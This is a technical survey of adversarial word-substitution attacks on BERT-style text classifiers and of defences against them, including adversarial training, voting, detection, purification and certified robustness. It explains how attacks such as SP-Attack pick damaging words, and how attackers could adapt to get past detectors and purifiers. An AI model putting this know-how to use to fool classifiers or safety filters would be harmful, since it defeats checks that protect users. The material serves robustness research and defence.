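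Computing κ exactly took 197 GPU hours for AG News, so the attack estimates it with gradients. It keeps the 50 most dangerous words and tries them at every position in a new text. It then picks the result with the best combination of sentence similarity and fluency from up to 50 successful ones. Estimating κ requires white-box access, but someone with that access could share the list of 50 words with people who lack it.

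| | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, SP-Attack | Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | Rotten Tomatoes, SP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65.2% | 82.7% | 72.4% | 93.5% |
| Successes with one changed word | 17.0% | 100% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Label preserved, according to people | 80% | 87% | 69% | 93% |

On SST-2 the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time, although that classifier was weak to begin with, with a clean accuracy of 80.6%.

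Xu and colleagues thus report both a high success rate and high validity, which is evidence that BERT also fails on text that makes sense. But the inserted word doesn't have to resemble the word it replaces, so synonym attacks could not produce most of these texts. When Yang and colleagues tested every possible swap of one word for a synonym, BERT withstood all of them on 80.0% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences. BERT is thus fairly robust to one synonym but very vulnerable to one freely chosen word, even though neither change usually alters the label people give.

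In the study by Xu and colleagues, people judged that 69% of TextFooler's altered film-review sentences kept their label, compared with 85.9% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Xu and colleagues asked people to check whether the original label still applied, while Dyrmishi's participants labelled each text without seeing the original. The samples also differed, so TextFooler's validity on sentiment tasks is uncertain by at least 17 percentage points or so.

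### How strict the rules should be

Strict thresholds also remove valid substitutions. In the running example, "movie" for "film" had an invented cosine of 0.88 and "amusing" for "funny" had 0.80. TFAdjusted would reject both, along with every other substitute in the example, and the classifier would count as robust only because the attack had no substitutes left to try. Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection based on their data, in which workers accepted some swaps with similarities well below 0.9 and 0.98.

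With its usual settings, TextFooler had a success rate of 85.0% on AG News. The rate fell to 25.0% when the thresholds stayed the same but each altered text was compared with the original rather than with the previous version. Raising the word threshold to 0.7 and the sentence threshold to 0.9 reduced it to 11.6%. On Yelp, the corresponding rates were 90.5%, 49.2% and 25.2%. These settings are milder than TFAdjusted's, so much of the drop under TFAdjusted does not depend on its extreme thresholds, though a good part of the remaining success on Yelp does depend on where the thresholds are set.

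Some attackers do not care whether their text looks natural. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDF files, whose readers don't mind that the document has been altered as long as they can understand it. A spammer or a propagandist, however, has to convince a reader who doesn't know about the alteration. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news with garbled names is no threat even if it passes the automatic filter, and they would drop the human test only for systems that do not involve or affect people. Both kinds of attacker need the text to keep its meaning, so validity matters to nearly every attacker and naturalness only to some.

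### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and recent studies often supplement or replace them with ratings from a language model. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which tested an attack on toxic-language tasks, used ratings from ChatGPT and from four people, who rated label, meaning and naturalness separately.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label texts that five hard-label attacks had altered to fool BERT. With their own attack, LBA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% on unaltered texts to 66.2% on altered ones for Rotten Tomatoes, from 89.4% to 87.4% for AG News, and from 93.3% to 91.9% for IMDB. The attack had changed the apparent sentiment of many short sentences from film reviews but hardly ever the topic of a news item. Yet GPT-4o rated only 15.5% of the altered news items as fully understandable, so this is another case where the label survived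 although the text was damaged.

Ten volunteers also labelled altered versions of 50 texts per dataset, made with a larger query budget. They gave LBA's texts the correct label 70.4% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 90.6% on IMDB, close to GPT-4o's results. On IMDB, they labelled only 64.4% of texts correctly for the older attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which had changed about five times as many words. Both attacks succeed 88.8% of the time at that budget, but multiplying by the share of texts labelled correctly gives about 80% for LBA and 57% for the older attack. Small differences between attacks mean little with only 50 texts, but the gap between these two is large.

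Such a judge is also a text classifier, so it can be attacked too. When Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model directly, LBA changed its label on 71.7% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Texts made to fool BERT are a milder test of the judge, but some may mislead both models. Models that judge meaning can also fail. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), manual inspection showed that a checker based on the Llama language model gave high similarity scores to altered texts that contained only fragments of the original.

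Language models also vary in how well they annotate ordinary text. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one human annotation with a model's and tests whether agreement among the annotators stays within an accepted margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Before using a model to annotate altered texts, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with human annotators on a sample of them.

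### Correcting accuracy under attack

Let c be clean accuracy on the attacked texts, a the accuracy under attack, and u the share of successful altered texts that are valid. The attack changed the label of a share c − a of all the texts. Of these, a share 1 − u are no evidence against the classifier, so they go back into the count of correct texts:

a′ = a + (1 − u)(c − a).

Li and colleagues' comparison of defences reports that undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 93.6% on the original texts to 19.1% under TextFooler, a drop of 74.5 points. The people Xu and colleagues questioned judged that 80% of TextFooler's altered AG News texts kept their label. If the other 20% are not counted as successful attacks, the corrected accuracy is 19.1 + 0.20 × 74.5 = 34.0%.

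| Which successes count | u | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 19.1% |
| Those that keep the label | 80% | 34.0% |
| Those in which every swap keeps the meaning | about 4% | about 91% |

The last row uses the estimate by Hauser and colleagues. The same attack on the same classifier can support the claim that BERT is fragile or that it is robust, depending on the standard. For a classifier that only has to sort news by topic, the relevant standard is whether altered texts keep their label, and by that standard BERT still fails on most items.

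These figures are rough because u comes from other experiments with somewhat different settings. A better estimate of u comes from judging a sample of the experiment's own altered texts. With 100 judged texts and u near 0.80, the margin of error is about 8 points on u and 6 points on a′. Each classifier needs its own sample, since an attack may have to use more extreme words against a robust classifier, and fewer of its successes would then be valid.

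The corrected figure is still only an upper bound. Write V(x) for the valid texts in the perturbation space B(x), and suppose that the judges make no mistakes. If a classifier is right on all of V(x), any success of the attack on x must be an invalid text, and the correction counts x as correct. Since V(x) is part of B(x), it follows that

robust accuracy on B ≤ robust accuracy on V ≤ a′.

The two sides of the second inequality can differ widely, because an attack stops at its first success. Suppose that it changes "a moving and funny film" to "a moving and laughable film", and the classifier labels the result negative. A judge rejects the altered text because "laughable" insults the film, so the correction counts the original phrase as correctly classified. But the classifier also mislabels "a stirring and amusing film", a valid alteration that the attack never tried. Continuing the search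 after each rejected text would lower the bound.

If the judges accept a text whose sentiment has changed, it is wrongly counted as a classifier error, and a′ may fall below the robust accuracy on V and no longer be an upper bound. If they reject a valid text, a′ becomes too high. The second mistake is the more likely one when the judge is a language model and the altered words cause it to misclassify the text too.

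## Defences by training, detection and purification

A valid altered text that changes the classifier's prediction exposes a fault in the classifier. Developers can try to remove the fault by training the classifier differently, or add a step at prediction time that detects or repairs altered texts. Many defences of both kinds rely on a list of synonyms and work best when the attacker uses the same list. The results also depend on whether researchers ran the attack on the complete defended system or reused texts that had fooled an undefended one.

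### Adding attacked texts to the training data

The simplest defence is data augmentation. Developers attack their own classifier on its training texts, add the altered texts that fool it to the training set with their original labels, and train again. If the classifier labels "a stirring and amusing film" as negative, they add the phrase to the training set as a positive example.

Adding adversarial texts to the training data covers very little of the perturbation space. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the whole AG News training set, they obtained 103,026 altered texts, fewer than one for each of the 120,000 items, whereas a single item of average length can have about 10^21 variants. The added texts are also ones that fooled the classifier before retraining, and a new attack can look for different texts that fool the retrained classifier.

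Attacking the current classifier throughout training keeps the altered texts up to date, but it is slow. Hauser and colleagues tried a faster method that makes random substitutions. In each training text, the method uses gradients to select the most important words, excluding stop words, up to a limit of 40% of the words. It replaces each selected word with one whose cosine similarity to it in counter-fitted embeddings is above 0.5. The probability of choosing a replacement is proportional to 1 minus the cosine, which favours distant words because attacks also favour them. If "film" could become "movie" (0.88) or "picture" (0.55), the weights would be 0.12 and 0.45, so "picture" would be chosen 79% of the time.

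| Training of BERT | AG News, clean accuracy | TextFooler success | Training time | Yelp, clean accuracy | TextFooler success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 84.99% | 19 min | 97.31% | 90.47% | 32 min |
| Attacked texts, made once | 94.26% | 56.20% | 45 h | 96.65% | 95.12% | 57 h |
| Attacked texts, made during training | 92.83% | 34.54% | 160 h | 95.94% | 59.52% | 108 h |
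| Random substitutions | 94.82% | 52.37% | 5.5 h | 97.10% | 29.79% | 9 h |

Training on attacked texts that were generated only once gave no protection on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect these texts were too easy, since many differed from the original by only one or two words. The random method did best on Yelp, although the slower training was still improving when they stopped it.

Random substitutions probably help because they expose the classifier to rare words. In AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training set, while their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. However, the method requires the defender to know where the attacker's synonyms come from, and Hauser and colleagues gave it the same vectors and cosine threshold as the attack.

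Training on attacked texts requires access to the attack, and the protection may not extend to other attacks. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this training raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler, but only from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack, a difference within sampling error.

Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the possible attacks with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two examples as well as on the examples themselves, including attacked texts. A blend might combine 70% of one text's numerical representation with 30% of another's, and its label is mixed in the same proportions. Li and colleagues found that mixup did no better than plain augmentation under TextFooler. On AG News, accuracy was 37.5% with mixup and 38.6% with plain augmentation, and on IMDB it was 19.0% with both.

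### Adversarial training in the embedding space

Adversarial training can avoid word lists altogether by altering the embeddings directly. Write X for the table of embeddings of a text x, and δ for a table of the same size that holds a change to every number in X. The training objective is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, f_θ for its class probabilities, L for the loss, and E for the average over the training texts. The inner maximum looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that worst point. The norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in δ, and ε limits it.

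Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), approaches it in steps:

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α g / ‖g‖ ).

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Dividing g by its norm gives every step the same length, α. The projection Π scales δ back to norm ε whenever a step makes its norm larger than ε.

After t steps from zero, the norm of δ is at most tα, whatever the limit. With three steps of length 0.1, for instance, it cannot exceed 0.3, so a limit of 1 would have no effect. A limit of 0.01 would shrink even the first step to a tenth of its length.

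PGD training updates the parameters only at the last δ. *FreeLB* (2019) introduced a variant that also learns from the intermediate steps, without extra computation, because the network already has to process those altered embeddings. The paper aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary texts and did not address defence against attacks, which may be why researchers usually set ε very small.

Li and colleagues varied the limit for both methods, using BERT on AG News.

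| Method | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Raising FreeLB's limit from 0.01 to 1 increased its accuracy under TextFooler by 15.3 points but did not increase it under BERT-Attack. PGD improved under both attacks, although one of its published figures must be wrong, because an accuracy of 45.2% under TextFooler and an attack success rate of 55.3% would imply a clean accuracy of 101%. Removing the limit gave the same results as setting it to 1, as expected from the step-length argument.

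A low limit probably fails because a word swap moves one row of X to another word's embedding, which is usually much farther away than 0.01. Training within such a small region teaches the network little about real substitutions.

FreeLB++, the version that Li and colleagues recommend, drops the limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. In their main experiment on AG News, its clean accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for undefended BERT. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 51.5%, up from 31.6% for ordinary FreeLB, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 41.8%, slightly below FreeLB's 43.9%. On IMDB, its accuracy was 93.2% on clean text, 45.3% under TextFooler and 39.9% under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues ran each attack on the trained classifier, which was the complete defence because FreeLB++ adds no step at prediction time.

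Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each fell with further steps. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps let δ move the embeddings so far that they no longer resemble the original text. Each extra step also requires another forward and backward pass, but the defender does not need to know the attacker's synonyms.

### Training inside the hull of a word's synonyms

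A limit on the norm allows equal movement in every direction, including directions that lead to no synonym. If the defender knows each word's substitution set, training can concentrate on the region containing those substitutes. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) use the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all (for three vectors, usually a triangle).

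Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the vectors v_1 to v_T of a word's substitutes, which include the word itself:

v̂ = Σ_j w_j v_j, with w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1.

Adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), by Dong and colleagues, computes the weights with a softmax over unconstrained numbers, so a gradient-based search of the convex hull needs no projection.

Most points in the hull are blends of words that no attacker could type. Equal weights on "funny", "amusing" and "comical", for example, give the average of the three word vectors. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty, proportional to the entropy −Σ_j w_j log w_j, from the quantity that the inner search maximises. Equal weights on three words have an entropy of 1.10, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have 0.39, and a single real word has 0, so the penalty steers the search towards points close to actual words. The network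 then learns to label the original text correctly and to give similar probabilities for it and for the worst point found.

On IMDB, adding the penalty with a weight of 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%.

The next table gives accuracy under attack on IMDB for two small networks, a recurrent LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). Jia and colleagues used the axis-aligned box because it allows proofs. The box contains every synonym but also a lot of unnecessary space.

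| Region used in training | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic attack | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Ball of fixed radius | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Axis-aligned box | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Part of the gain comes from the word vectors. Because v̂ is a weighted average of all the substitutes' vectors, each training step adjusts them all together. When Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM in the ordinary way with the finished vectors, it still had 73.4% accuracy under attack.

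The Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains on random points in the same hull. It draws the weights that define each point from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. At prediction time, it combines the outputs for several randomly altered copies of the text.

ASCC and DNE both assume that the defender has the attacker's synonyms, which was true in the IMDB tests. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker and defender different synonym sources, BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was only 28.2% with ASCC and 28.7% with DNE.

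### Contrastive training and label smoothing

Contrastive training tries to give a text and its altered version nearly the same internal representation before the network learns any labels. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* uses the loss

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z′_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ],

where z_i represents the text, z′_i its altered version, and z_k runs over a stored queue of representations containing z′_i and many other texts. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and less similar texts. Minimising the loss pulls the two versions together and pushes other texts away.

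The altered versions come from an attack that repeatedly replaces the most influential word with the candidate that most increases the loss. BERT proposes the candidates, and the attack keeps those whose counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's. The defender does not need the attacker's exact synonym list, but TextFooler uses the same filter, so its synonyms overlap with the defender's.

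Afterwards, the network learned to predict the labels, either from ordinary texts or through adversarial training with newly attacked texts in every batch. TextFooler then attacked each trained classifier on all 7,600 AG News test items and 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training of BERT | AG News, clean accuracy | TextFooler success | IMDB, clean accuracy | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
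| Contrastive, then ordinary | 94.3% | 80.7% | 92.4% | 87.8% |
| Adversarial | 94.4% | 25.1% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Contrastive, then adversarial | 94.4% | 23.5% | 91.9% | 74.4% |

The relation a = c(1 − s) gives accuracies under attack on AG News of about 12%, 18%, 71% and 72%. Contrastive training is therefore a weak defence by itself. Adding it to adversarial training makes little difference, just beyond sampling error on AG News and well within it on IMDB.

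The distances between representations follow the same pattern. On AG News, the average distance between a text and its altered version was 2.4 after ordinary training, 1.8 after contrastive training and 0.7 after adversarial training. However, contrastive training doesn't need labels, so developers could use much larger collections of text. When the texts for contrastive training came from DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries, TextFooler's success rate on AG News was 84.0%, so about half of the small gain remained.

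Label smoothing changes only the training target. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class, which the network can approach only by making the gap between the logits ever larger. Smoothing with strength η changes the target for class c to

q_c = (1 − η) · 1[c = y] + η/K,

where K is the number of classes. With η = 0.1 and the four classes of AG News, the target is 92.5% for the correct class and 2.5% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of ln(0.925/0.025) = 3.6, and larger gaps increase it.

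Label smoothing requires no knowledge of synonyms, but its training targets do not account for altered texts either. It changes the classifier's confidence directly, so TextFooler's success rate could fall only because the scores have become less informative. A test of label smoothing should therefore include a hard-label attack.

### Averaging over randomly altered copies

The remaining defences run at inference time. Hauser and colleagues first train the classifier with random substitutions, then make eight copies of each incoming text. In each copy they replace a random 40% of the words, excluding stop words, with words whose cosine similarity to the original is above the same threshold. They add up the logits from the eight copies and choose the class with the highest total.

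The example classifier mislabels an attacker's input, "a stirring and amusing film", because it contains both "stirring" and "amusing". If the defence classifies many copies, each with one of the three content words replaced at random, on average two-thirds of them will lose "stirring" or "amusing", so the correct label usually wins the vote. SAFER and RanMASK also classify many random copies, to prove robustness guarantees.

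On AG News, the copies reduced TextFooler's success rate from 52.37% to 3.93% and clean accuracy from 94.82% to 93.84%. The 52.37% comes from an attack on the retrained classifier. Hauser and colleagues obtained the 3.93% by applying the copies to texts that the attack had already finished, rather than by attacking the complete system. They acknowledge that an attacker could not separate the two steps in practice, and leave open how often an attack on the whole system would succeed.

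Finished adversarial texts are easy to repair because the classifier often mislabels them by only a narrow margin. Hiding a random 5% of the tokens corrected 63% of the altered AG News items, averaged over three attacks. An attacker who queried the complete system would keep substituting words until the summed logits also gave the wrong label. Such an attack would be harder because the random copies make the scores vary between queries, but it might succeed far more than 4% of the time.

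El Lel and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, combine three defences of this kind:

- Frequency-guided substitution replaces rare words with more common synonyms.
- Random synonym substitution classifies several copies and takes a vote.
- Random lexicon substitution replaces about a third of the words, apart from stop words, with arbitrary words from the training texts, and averages the predictions for nine copies.

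The first two need a synonym dictionary, while the third needs no synonyms. A small classifier trained on altered and unaltered texts then combines the three predictions.

The defences were tested on IMDB and Yelp reviews with three networks, against the attacks PWWS, TextFooler and BAE. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.5% to 4.4% under PWWS, and random lexicon substitution restored it to 93%. Across all the tests, this defence restored accuracy to an average of 83.7%, and the best combination restored it to 93.17%.

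These results also come from finished texts, produced by attacks on the undefended networks. El Lel and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt. The 93.5% figure is not the clean accuracy of a defended system. On a mixture of altered and unaltered texts, the combination using logistic regression had an average precision of 81.74%, so nearly one in five of its positive findings was wrong.

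Surprisingly, arbitrary words restored accuracy better than synonyms did. The verdict appears many times in a long review, so the review can lose a third of its words and remain clearly positive. Short texts have less repetition. When Hauser and colleagues hid 30% of the tokens in unaltered AG News items, accuracy dropped to 76.25%, so the method would probably reduce accuracy much more on short news items and SST-2 sentences than on IMDB reviews.

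### Detecting altered texts

A detector flags suspicious texts and leaves the classifier as it is. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which appeared at the AAAI conference, measure how much a text's embedding moves when they hide one of its words. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the embedding e of the whole text by averaging the numbers in the network's last layer.
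2. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, and take the top 20.
3. Hide each of these words in turn, compute the new embedding e_k, and record the sensitivity s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k).
4. Give the sensitivities and gradient sizes, in the order of the words, to a small recurrent network trained to tell altered texts from unaltered ones.

The average sensitivity was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. Choosing the 20 words at random gave nearly the same ratio between the two, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not only the swapped words. The gradient ranking still improves detection. For texts that TextFooler altered to attack RoBERTa on AG News, detection accuracy was 88.7% with the gradient ranking and 77.5% with random words.

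The table compares GPS with two older detectors. TextShield combines four networks that take gradient-based word scores as input, and the sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss rises around a text.

| Dataset and classifier | Attack | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 88.7% | 89.3% | 87.4% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 84.5% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
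| AG News, DeBERTa | TextFooler | 88.4% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| AG News, DeBERTa | BERT-Attack | 83.9% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 91.9% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 84.5% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | TextFooler | 85.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | BERT-Attack | 75.5% | 73.1% | 79.7% |

GPS performs about as well as TextShield on AG News and better on IMDB, although the sharpness detector beats GPS on BERT-Attack on IMDB. GPS does not need a synonym list, but it does need gradient access and altered texts to train on. These texts can come from a different word-level attack than the one being detected. A detector trained on TextFooler's sentiment texts had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. A detector trained on an attack that makes typing errors scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

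These percentages measure how often the detector correctly identifies whether a text has been altered, not clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. Suppose a detector is wrong on 11.3% of both altered and unaltered texts, and 1% of texts are altered. Among 10,000 texts, it would flag about 89 of the 100 altered ones and 1,119 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so only 7% of its warnings would be correct. A service that refused every flagged text would refuse more than a tenth of the texts from ordinary users.

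Tuck and Verma tested only altered texts that had already fooled the classifier and did not rerun the attacks against the classifier and detector together. An attacker who can see whether the system rejects a text could treat avoiding rejection as another constraint, like the sentence-similarity filter, and keep searching until a candidate changed the label and passed the detector.

### Purifying the text or its embedding

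A purifier is meant to undo the attack before the text reaches the classifier. Some do this by rewriting the text. *MaskPure* (2024) hides random words and fills in the gaps, which may remove a harmful substitute by chance. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the text, so the defender does not have to describe what an altered word looks like.

Dang and Ma (2025), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, repair the sentence embedding instead. Their system, MC²F, presented at AAAI in 2026, assumes that the embeddings of clean texts lie in a limited region and that attacks push them out of it. They examined this on SST-2 with BERT and TextFooler. By one standard measure, the distance between the clean and altered embeddings was 0.0025, compared with 0.0007 between two halves of one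 clean class. The two groups therefore differ, though individual texts can still overlap.

The first part of MC²F, a normalising flow, estimates how probable an embedding z is among clean texts. It learns a field of velocities v that carries points from a standard normal distribution to the embeddings of clean texts. Following the field backwards from z leads to a starting point z₀, and

log p(z) = log p_N(z₀) − ∫ div v dt.

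Here p_N is the normal density, and the divergence div v measures how strongly the field spreads points apart. Spreading points lowers the density. If log p(z) is below a threshold, the second part of the system moves z to the clean region along the shortest path under a learned distance measure that varies with position. Other embeddings pass through unchanged, which helps preserve clean accuracy.

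MC²F needs no synonym list, but training it requires attacked texts. One term in its loss compares the classifier's probabilities for a clean text with those for the same text after attack and purification. Removing that term lowered accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 53.8% to 48.6%. Removing another term, which preserves the overall shape of the clean region, lowered it to 32.9%.

On AG News, the full system achieved a clean accuracy of 95.13%, compared with 94.68% for undefended BERT, a difference within sampling error. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 14.7% to 53.8%. Under BERT-Attack, its accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best rival defence.

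Dang and Ma probably reran the attacks against the complete system, although they do not say so outright. TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 306 to 561, which would not happen with reused texts. That makes the result stronger evidence than the figures for voting and detection, but the attacks were standard ones that were not adapted to the purifier. When a swap pushes an embedding past the threshold, the purifier moves it back, and the probability of the correct class may rise again. A greedy attack would then discard the swap, even if it was a useful step towards a text that the purifier cannot repair. An attack designed for MC²F could look for texts that change the predicted label while their embeddings still pass as clean.

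## Certified accuracy: guarantees against every allowed substitution

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of texts that have a certificate. A certificate is a proof that the classifier correctly labels every version of the text in the perturbation space. Most certificates come from one of two methods. Interval bound propagation computes limits on every number inside the network, while randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over its predictions on randomly altered copies of the text.

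### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation has four steps:

1. For each word, collect the embeddings of everything in its substitution set and record the lowest value ℓ_j and the highest value u_j of each coordinate j. These limits form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. At a linear layer, which computes z = Σ_j a_j x_j + b, find the value μ at the centre of the box and the radius r = Σ_j |a_j| (u_j − ℓ_j)/2. Then z must lie between μ − r and μ + r.
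3. At a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, apply the function to both limits.
4. Certify the text if the lower limit of the correct class's logit exceeds the upper limit of every other logit.

Suppose that only "funny" can change in "a moving and funny film", that the other words add nothing to the calculation, and that each embedding has two coordinates. The numbers below are invented.

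| Quantity | funny | amusing | comical | Computed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive logit, h₁ − h₂ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Negative logit, 0.5 h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

For h₁, the centre of the box is (2.5, 1.5), so μ = 3 and r = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and h₁ lies between 2 and 4. The positive logit is at least 1 and the negative logit is at most 0.5, so the phrase gets a certificate.

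The limits are wider than necessary. The lowest positive logit, 1, combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 1, but no word produces that pair. In the box, h₁ equals 2 only at the corner (2, 1), where h₂ is 0 and there is no word. If the negative logit were 1.5 h₂, its upper limit would be 1.5 and the proof would fail, although the classifier would still classify all three words correctly.

The method needs only one pass through the network, however many variants the text has. For one of their networks, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

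### Training a network to have narrow limits

An ordinary network gets almost no certificates, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

(1 − κ) L + κ L_max,

where L is the usual loss, L_max is the highest loss that the computed limits allow, and κ sets the balance between them. They began with boxes shrunk almost to a point and enlarged them during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors, so that the synonyms of a word came to fit more snugly in a box. Without that step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews they used for tuning.

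An attacker could replace each word with any of up to eight neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, as long as a language model did not assign the result too low a probability. The next table compares the earlier IMDB results for the convolutional network with those for two other small networks, again under the genetic attack. The simplest network averages the word vectors before classifying.

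| Network | Ordinary training, certified | Ordinary training, under attack | Trained for proofs, certified | Trained for proofs, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.1% | 7.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

Training the networks to be provably robust brought the two bounds within two points of each other for all three networks. It also lowered clean accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. That network's remaining failures were mostly on reviews it had classified with low confidence before the attack. It had given the correct class a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's failures.

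### Why the limits widen in transformers

Jia and colleagues suspect that the LSTM did worst because it processes a review word by word, so any slack in the limits can grow over a long chain of calculations. Transformers such as BERT pose a further difficulty because each layer uses self-attention, which replaces the numbers for a word with a weighted average of numbers from all the words in the text. The weights come from a softmax over scores, which are products of numbers that depend on the words. A swap can therefore change both the weights and the numbers they multiply.

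In a text of two words whose attention scores each lie between −1 and 1, each attention weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If the weights are used to average numbers between 1 and 2, the result must also lie between 1 and 2. But interval bounds treat the two weights separately, so they allow both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, although the weights must add up to 1. The computed limits are therefore 0.24 and 3.52, more than three times as far apart as the true ones. If each of BERT's 12 layers tripled the width of the range, the final range would be about 530,000 times too wide.

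*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) reduces the problem by bounding each number with linear functions of earlier numbers instead of fixed limits. This keeps track of quantities that depend on the same word, so some of their changes can cancel out. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a later method that also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) obtains better results on an SST-2 transformer with tighter bounds on the softmax. Progress has been slow, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the field as at a very early stage.

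### Certifying a vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from any classifier, called the base classifier, without analysing the network's internals. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the text, has the base classifier label each one, and returns the most common label.

Let p_c be the probability that a random copy receives label c. Suppose that no allowed substitution can change any of these probabilities by more than Δ. The leading class can then lose at most Δ and a rival can gain at most Δ, so the label is safe if

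p_A − p_B > 2Δ,

where A is the leading class and B its closest rival. Nobody can label every possible copy, so researchers estimate the probabilities from a sample. They use the low end of a confidence interval for p_A and the high end for p_B. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and not with certainty.

The methods differ in how they alter the copies, which determines Δ.

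Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word at random with one from a larger set of related words, up to 100 by default. If the attacker changes "funny" to "amusing", the copies will draw from the set for "amusing" instead. When the two sets share 90 of their 100 words, the change makes no difference to 90% of the draws. Let q_i be the smallest such overlap between the i-th word and any of its synonyms. Then

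Δ = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_L.

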